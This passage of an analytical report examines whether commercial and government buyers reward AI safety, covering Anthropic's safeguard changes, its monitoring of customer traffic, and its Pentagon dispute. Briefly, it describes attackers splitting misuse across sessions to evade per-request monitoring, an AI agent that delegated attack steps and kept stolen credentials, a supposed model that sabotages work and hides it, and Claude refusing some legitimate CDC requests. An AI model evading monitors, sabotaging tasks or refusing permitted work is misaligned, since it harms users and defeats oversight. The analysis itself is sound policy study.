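According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic responded in September with updated models that triggered the safeguards less often. The company said medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios described this as Anthropic dialling back some of its safeguards.

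We can't tell from these figures whether the models became more dangerous. Dangerous requests are rare, so almost every intervention is a false alarm. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about biology are with people who intend harm. If a filter intervenes 20,000 times and catches 90 of those people, the other 19,910 interventions are false alarms. The developer then cuts interventions by 85 per cent, to 3,000, which it could do in two ways.

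| | Before | After, with a more accurate filter | After, with a less sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Dangerous conversations caught | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 19,910 | 2,910 | 2,960 |

Customers would notice almost no difference between the last two columns, because they see false alarms but never see the dangerous conversations that other people had. Commercial pressure therefore rewards the developer for cutting interventions, whether or not the cut comes from better accuracy. Only the developer's conscience or an outside check can ensure that it does. Commercial pressure does still give developers a reason to fund more accurate filters, which benefit everyone.

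OpenAI was more cautious in the same week. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest of those capabilities. It also warned users that safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop their tasks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Axios expected them to keep switching between optimism and caution as they tried to reassure both investors and regulators. OpenAI's choice is evidence that a developer can accept annoying some customers, at least when its model is strong enough that they are likely to stay.

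### Customers who objected to data retention

The dispute over stored data is the clearest case of a safety practice conflicting with what business customers wanted. Many regulated companies buy AI under zero data retention, which means the supplier analyses their prompts and the model's responses, then discards them. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company kept prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offered those models.

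Anthropic gave its reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). A sophisticated attacker can divide a job into many tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless. Stolen passwords and access keys are hard to spot for the same reason. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it cannot detect the pattern. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented by Anthropic, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

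The practice therefore protected outsiders as well as customers, but it placed a considerable burden on customers. A company that let Anthropic store its data had to notify its own clients, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some companies also work under strict rules about who may read legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Many of these companies said they understood the security argument but found it difficult to use the models on those terms.

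*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the retention problem among several possible reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was paying for a safety practice that lost it sales, so in the condition for when a practice pays, the change in the chance of winning a contract was negative.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It works as follows:

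1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.
3. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer. By the time of the public beta in November this took the form of a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
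4. The customer's own staff investigate and decide what to do. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

Where a customer reaches the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers had objected to who did the review, not to the review itself. Large banks helped design the system, and the head of security at Wells Fargo said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". Companies that wanted only convenience could have pushed for no monitoring across sessions. These customers accepted it, which supports the view that careful developers and careful customers share interests.

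The support has limits. Help Net Security notes that the design group was a self-selected set of large buyers, not a survey of the market. These buyers also gave up very little. Anthropic's safeguards do not affect the model's behaviour, price or usage limits, and customers pay only their cloud provider's storage fees. The monitoring also protects customers by detecting stolen passwords and misbehaving agents. Their acceptance shows that customers will tolerate measures that protect outsiders when they also benefit from those measures.

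The new arrangement may also protect outsiders less well than the old one. A company has a strong reason to act on an alert that a thief is using its account. It has less reason to act if its own agent has broken into somebody else's system, and none if the people in charge are misusing the model. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention any duty on customers to investigate alerts or report what they find. It also did not say how long the rolling window is, so outsiders cannot judge whether an attacker could avoid detection by working slowly.

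Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until the new system was ready. The public beta arrived almost three months later, in late November. During that period, some of Anthropic's largest customers could use these models without the monitoring across sessions that the company had said it needed to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The risk may have been small, since a big bank is an unlikely attacker, but Anthropic had cited stolen credentials as one of the dangers. A developer that considered the monitoring essential could have kept the 30-day rule until the replacement worked, but Anthropic evidently judged that the sales were worth more.

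Competition probably hastened that decision. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack, which expected the new terms to appeal to customers whom the June rule had put off. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes data retention as part of the two companies' growing competition for business customers. Since both now offer monitoring that lets customers hold their own data, neither has to drop monitoring to match the other. Common terms across developers would have protected the original rule in the same way, but no buyer was asking for them.

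### Whether Anthropic's growth shows demand for safety

Anthropic's sales provide another test of this view. In February 2026 the company lost federal business after refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The refusal should have helped attract business customers if they care about principled suppliers, or driven them away if they wanted to avoid a supplier in conflict with the government.

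Revenue kept growing quickly, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter 45 per cent above the second. That is hard to reconcile with a mass departure of worried customers, and it suggests that a developer with a large commercial market can survive a fight with Washington. It is much weaker evidence on whether the refusal won any business. The disputed uses were domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which few companies would want from an AI supplier, so the refusal made no difference to most customers.

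In its S-1, Anthropic presents the dispute as a risk rather than a selling point. It warns investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere, as Nolan reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a further warning that the company's position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so these warnings are not forecasts, but they do show that Anthropic's lawyers thought its safety stance could hurt the business as well as help it. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the brand and says a failure could damage customers' trust, but it adds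 that investors should also watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

The slowdown in the third quarter is more informative than the growth, because Anthropic's safety reputation was much the same in August as in May, while its products had changed relative to its rivals'. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's model quality suffered for a time, with users disliking several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, and nobody outside the company can separate the causes, but it fits the Menlo surveys, in which market share went to whoever had the strongest model.

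For ordinary errors, a defender of the view could rightly say that capability and safety largely go together, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both more useful and safer. This explains why Amodei could find synergies between them. They conflict when safety requires a developer to slow down, which it could afford to do alone if its customers paid enough for caution. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators inside the company on its own, but it will take the other steps in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

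## The view that a supplier's safety limits are a risk to the buyer

Anthropic redesigned its data retention rule with business customers who disliked it. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) also disliked limits that Anthropic put on its models, but that dispute ended when the department excluded the company from its supply chain. The department considers a supplier that restricts lawful uses a danger to the military that depends on it, so it uses its purchasing power to make suppliers drop such restrictions.

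### The case for "any lawful use"

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned this view into a purchasing rule in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. Within 180 days, every contract through which the department bought AI services had to include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the supplier's policy. Hegseth also told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads that instruction as covering a developer's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

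The best argument for the rule is that militaries depend on the tools they plan around. If they lose one during an operation, people can die, so commanders need to know beforehand that it will work for anything the law allows. A supplier's limit makes that uncertain even when the supplier means well, because somebody has to decide whether a particular mission falls under it. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles has to react within seconds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a ban on autonomous weapons covers it. If the supplier settles such questions, commanders have to wait for an answer from a company that has no responsibility for the mission.

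In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin cites a declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the department. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, having to call a supplier in the middle of a mission would be a problem for a commander.

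The argument also rests on democratic accountability. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and voters can replace the president, but nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. A supplier that forbids something lawful overrules people who answer to the public. Someone can accept this argument without approving of the current administration, since another company could refuse to support a war that a different president and Congress had agreed on.

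Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, defends a moderate version of this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of mission-critical AI takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer argues that this creates uncertainty about what the military can do.

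The administration does not present its position as a choice against safety. President Trump also demanded reliable and controllable AI in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 2026. That demand is compatible with rejecting suppliers' limits, because a model that misreads orders is as useless to a commander as one whose maker forbids the mission.

The position is weakest where the law is thin or out of date. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. If so, "any lawful use" permits things that Congress never considered. The natural reply is that Congress should change the law, rather than a company filling the gap by contract. Tillipman largely agrees that contracts are the wrong place to settle such questions, but argues that if the government interprets the law, acts on its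 interpretation and punishes a contractor that disagrees, nobody outside the executive branch checks it in time.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out almost nothing the department wanted to do, and the disagreement was about who sets the limits.

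### From a $200m agreement to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200m, to build AI into its work.

Tillipman identifies this as an other transaction agreement, a type of federal agreement outside the standard acquisition rules. An ordinary contract under the FAR comes with default clauses and a disputes process, whereas here the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves, including what happens when they disagree. The military also accessed Claude through other companies, such as through Palantir's Maven Smart System on classified networks, so Anthropic's agreements with those companies mattered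 too.

Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department cleared Anthropic for secret work while those two limits were in force, and did not identify the company as a supply-chain risk until March 2026.

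In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei cited the gap in surveillance law and argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

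Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products on security grounds. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

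Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on 3 March.

Together these measures went far beyond cancelling a contract:

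- The department would stop buying from Anthropic.
- Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department.
- Companies that did business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Hegseth announced this ban on social media.
- Civilian agencies had to stop using Claude too.

Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier, but Anthropic challenged its other measures. The department had a serious reason to ban contractors from using Claude in defence work. Contractors build other companies' models into what they sell, so ending the department's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from the systems it relied on. That reason does not apply to a contractor that uses Claude to write its marketing copy.

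### Two designations and two courts

The department relied on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
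| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September, 2–1 |

The early rulings also differed. In late March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing its ban while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the effect was that Anthropic could not have defence contracts and contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep buying it and contractors could use it elsewhere.

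In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and the department and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it for use. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

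The remaining claim, that Anthropic was not trustworthy, rested on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage either. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

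A month after Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's own statements about Claude. The company trains restrictions into the model to prevent tasks it does not want done, and those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

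The majority then applied the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk to these facts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, the judges took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On those meanings, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny the government some of the model's functions. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant because the definition, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

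Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, gives the majority's answers to Anthropic's other arguments:

- **No kill switch.** Anthropic said it could not shut down a deployed model. The judges replied that it shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI that remains "trapped in amber".
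- **Milder measures.** The statute requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The judges accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.
- **Notice.** Any failure to warn the company in advance was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to the department and lost.
- **Free speech.** The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

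The reply about new versions is the strongest of these. Lin found that a deployed model cannot change, but a military that needs the next model in six months must still trust whoever trains it. Testing each version deals with part of that worry. However, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Such a system is hard to test completely, though this is true of every supplier's models.

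Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and Henderson thought it should similarly refer to intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. A contractor that openly states and enforces its restrictions does not act this way. Henderson wrote that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own, and any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty".

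The majority's best argument is the difference in wording between the two statutes. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law and chose the broader "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, responds that what members of Congress said about the threats they had in mind counts against relying on dictionary definitions to interpret the 2018 law.

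The majority's reading is also too broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading every one of them manipulates its product to deny some functions. A supplier must then rely on the secretary choosing not to act, or on the requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The court let Hegseth satisfy that requirement without a detailed inquiry, so the requirement is unlikely to restrain a secretary who wants to make an example of a supplier.

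On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation stands until the full court takes the case.

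### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI did not publish the full text or say what kind of contract it was. The account of the terms below therefore relies on the parts it disclosed, which Tillipman analyses in detail.

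The agreement permits "any lawful use". For controversial uses, it refers to existing law and policy, such as the department's policy on autonomous weapons and the laws on domestic surveillance. OpenAI says the contract ties these references to the rules "as they exist today", which would protect it if the rules were later loosened, but outsiders cannot check how that works without the contract's text.

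Altman announced amendments on 2 March after a public backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under the new language, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

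Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the surveillance clause. The reference to applicable laws may mean that the clause forbids only what the government already considers illegal. The word "intentionally" might also exempt a search for foreign targets that incidentally collects information on thousands of Americans. The contract would need to define domestic surveillance to rule this out, and OpenAI has disclosed no such definition.

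Both companies say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They differ on who decides what counts.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Explicit prohibitions on two uses | Any lawful use, with references to existing law and policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic, which would keep the power to enforce them | The government, with any dispute coming afterwards |
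| Technical control after deployment | None over its government models | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, monitors them and can update its filters |
| Department's response | Exclusion | Agreement |

OpenAI's legal position is much weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to something the government is doing usually has to keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. The supplier might be able to terminate, but by then the government has already used the model in the way the supplier objects to. The supplier may also be unable to withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use its powers to keep the model until a replacement was ready.

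OpenAI therefore relies on what it calls its safety stack. It keeps the models on its own cloud infrastructure, runs classifiers (filters that detect prohibited uses) and involves staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". In one respect, though, it is stronger than anything Anthropic had. OpenAI says it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, records risk scores but cannot block requests based on them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

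OpenAI has more means of interfering with a model during an operation than Anthropic did, yet the department excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. This weakens its argument that the danger is supplier interference. Its main objection was evidently to a supplier claiming the authority to refuse, which OpenAI had given up on paper. Tillipman points out that nobody has settled what happens if OpenAI's filters block something lawful. Hegseth's instruction to avoid models with usage constraints suggests that the department would expect OpenAI to lift the block.

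Altman seems to understand how fragile the arrangement is. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would tolerate a safety stack it found annoying. But he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

Altman had an interest in making his own deal look like the responsible option, and his remark is a prediction about xAI, not evidence of what the company has agreed to. Still, the remark seems to describe the incentive accurately, since a buyer with several good enough models can choose the one with the fewest conditions.

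### What suppliers can learn from the dispute

Most purchasing requirements make a supplier add something, but "any lawful use" makes it give up its own limits. A developer that keeps its limits on military use cannot win these contracts, and the designation also costs it sales through defence contractors. Anthropic gave the court evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company that cares only about profit would not keep such limits unless other customers paid for them.

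Several facts suggest that the government has not made safety itself unprofitable. The department bought Claude for more than a year while the two prohibitions were in force, and it accepted OpenAI's filters. The government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos after banning its other models, which suggests that officials still valued the company's technology and trusted it enough to use it. In his June memorandum, President Trump asked for reliable and controllable AI, which is much of what safety researchers work on. A developer could test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights from theft, publish the results and still sign an "any lawful use" contract, since none of those practices restricts what the customer can do.

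The lesson is less reassuring for developers because the courts disagree about what the government was punishing. In cases about the same company and the same week, the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted over a contract term, while Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic. A developer that reads Lin's order may also conclude that publicly warning about military AI is a commercial risk, even though the order declared the punishment illegal. Anthropic had to litigate for almost six months to get that judgment and still lacks access to defence contracts.

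The line between controlling use and making a model safe is also less clear than the department's position implies. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude might be unreliable and select the wrong target. Suppliers of aircraft and medicines routinely tell customers what their products cannot safely do, and a buyer that wants reliable AI should want the same information. The department could reasonably reply that it will take the warning, do its own tests and make the decision itself. That would be sensible if its tests were good enough and it gave the results more weight than speed, but Hegseth's memo gives some reason to doubt that it would put the results first.

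The same overlap exists for safeguards against mass-casualty misuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has obvious reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners worked to adapt the service to the agency's needs, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith. Tailoring a model for a trusted customer is probably the best solution in such cases. But a refusal also denies a government user a function, which was enough for the D.C. Circuit's majority when it considered Claude's restrictions. An official could use the ruling against a filter that blocks help with biological weapons as easily as against a ban on surveillance.

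Some practices meant to prevent loss of control would be even harder to reconcile with the department's position. Suppose a developer discovers after release that its model sometimes sabotages the work it is given and hides this from users. The developer would want every customer to stop using the model at once. A careful military would want to know about the problem and might well agree to stop. But to enforce a recall, the developer would need the power to switch off a model the military was using, which was the power Michael feared Anthropic had.

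## The view that buyers will not pay to prevent harm to others

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who controls a model after the government buys it. It did not test whether a buyer would pay a developer to protect strangers. Sceptics think that few buyers would, for four reasons that build on each other:

1. Customers pay to avoid losses that they would bear themselves.
2. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the contract.
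3. Customers will therefore pay less for prevention than it is worth to society.
4. A developer that skips the prevention can sell sooner or more cheaply, and so wins business from one that does not.

Arthur Pigou described this kind of problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), using the example of railway engines whose sparks burn the woods beside the line. If the railway does not have to compensate the owners of the woods, it has no financial reason to prevent the fires. Economists call such harm an external cost. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two sides could settle the problem themselves if bargaining were cheap enough. A few landowners might manage to pay a railway to fit spark guards. The future victims of an engineered pandemic could not do the same, because there might be millions of them and none of them knows they will be a victim.

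To see how large the gap can be, suppose a developer can remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. Doing so costs $75m, mostly through a delayed release. The developer's 1,000 business customers would together bear 1 per cent of the catastrophe's cost.

| Who is paying | Their share of the loss | Most they should pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | $100m | $10,000 |
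| All 1,000 customers together | $100bn | $10m |
| The US government, counting only American losses (about a quarter) | $2.5tn | $250m |
| Everyone | $10tn | $1bn |

Prevention is worth 13 times what it costs to the world as a whole, but the customers would not buy it even if they pooled their money. They probably would not pool it, since each would benefit whether or not it contributed. A customer also cannot protect itself by choosing a careful supplier, because another supplier's model could cause the catastrophe.

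Tomei and colleagues want markets to play a larger part in governing AI, but they too describe AI risk as a market failure and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They value a company's AI investment with this formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) is how much that return could vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes variation. E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless the company chooses to count it. Suppose a company expects $10m from an AI system, with a σ of $4m and a λ of 0.5. The system is worth $8m to the company. A more reliable model that halves σ raises the value to $9m, so the company would pay up to $1m extra for it. A test that makes a pandemic less likely has almost no effect on these numbers, so the company would pay almost nothing for it.

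Some customers will pay to prevent harm to others. Quartz reports that Anthropic's paid consumer subscriptions more than doubled in the months after its standoff with the Pentagon began, and that its Claude app briefly topped Apple's download charts. Some of those subscribers probably wanted to reward the company for its refusal. But many Americans might worry about mass surveillance of Americans for their own sake, and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. Companies also have less freedom than individuals to spend money on a principle, because a purchasing manager has to justify the price.

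### Who could pay on outsiders' behalf

Governments buy with public money and are supposed to care about harm to the public, so the sceptics' argument does not apply to a government that acts for all its citizens. In the example, the US government should be willing to pay up to $250m for a practice that costs $75m, even if it ignores harm to people abroad.

The official who signs the contract works for one agency with its own budget and mission. If that agency pays more for a safer model, it bears the whole extra cost, while the entire country benefits. When GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government, it listed two key features of the agreement, a nominal price and technical help with rapid adoption. The official may fear blame if the agency's own model causes an incident, but would not be at fault for a catastrophe that started with a private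 customer. Congress or the White House can correct these incentives by imposing a requirement on every agency.

In June 2026, the government acted on a risk to outsiders without using a contract. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking them offline for everyone. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, the reported cause was that Amazon researchers had found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models could do the same. Dozens of security executives defended the capability as normal in a model that writes secure code.

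The order cost Anthropic sales to every customer of those two models until the department lifted it. No agency could have done that by cancelling its own subscription. Roytburg quotes a cloud analyst who thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. Officials who worry about harm to people outside their agencies may therefore see little reason to work through purchasing.

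Liability law that lets victims sue also gives developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, and developers can pass the cost on to customers in their prices. Liability works best for moderate harms with a clear cause. After a catastrophe, victims might struggle to prove which model was involved or that the developer had been careless, and a bankrupt developer could not pay them.

Selling to the military may weaken liability further. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. It is unclear how this would apply to an AI model, but if it did, the warning condition would at least give developers a reason to tell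 the Pentagon about worrying test results.

Insurance could make the developer pay for these future claims today, through premiums. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who faced rising premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Some installed new roofs, which reduced the damage and helped them negotiate better rates. This is harder for AI because many businesses build on the same few models. An insurer normally relies on its customers not all having accidents at once, but one fault in a popular model could affect customers in many industries.

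The insurance industry may also lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and the money goes towards the insurer's claims. The bonds would bring in more capital, but the current market for them is worth tens of billions of dollars, compared with the $10 trillion loss in the example. They can also pay out too little or too late if the trigger for payment does not match the actual losses.

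Customers also pay to prevent some harm to others without meaning to, because a few of the measures that protect them also protect strangers. This helps only as far as the customer benefits. A bank might pay for security that keeps criminals away from its data, but it has little reason to pay ten times as much to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the AI model.

Finally, a developer's owners could decide to bear the cost themselves. According to its share registration, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to elect a majority of its board. These arrangements give outsiders some representation that they would not get from customers, but they do not bind Anthropic's rivals.

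### How small federal contracts are

Even a government determined to protect outsiders might not spend enough on AI to influence developers. Anthropic's $200m agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100m a year, and the company grew so fast that this soon became a trivial share of its revenue.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate | $100m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9bn | 1.1% |
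| February 2026 | $14bn | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | $47bn | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67bn | 0.15% |

The first figure comes from Quartz and the next two from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The last is four times the quarterly revenue of $16.8bn that Anthropic reported to investors, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

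OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same $200m ceiling in 2025. For Google, $100m a year would be about 0.03 per cent of the $350bn in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2024. That share understates Google's federal business, since agencies also buy its cloud services and office software.

Civilian agencies had even less money at stake. Under the GSA agreement, each agency paid Anthropic $1 for up to a year of Claude, so an agency could withhold only $1 by refusing to buy.

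Developers accept such prices because they expect to earn more later. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises what the company's executives told a federal court in March 2026. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, said that annual recurring revenue from government customers had quadrupled between December and January, and that he expected it to exceed $500m in 2026 and reach several billion dollars within five years. That $500m would have been about 3.6 per cent of the company's total revenue at February's level and less than 1 per cent at the third quarter's, so federal business would have to grow very quickly just to keep its share.

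### What exclusion can cost

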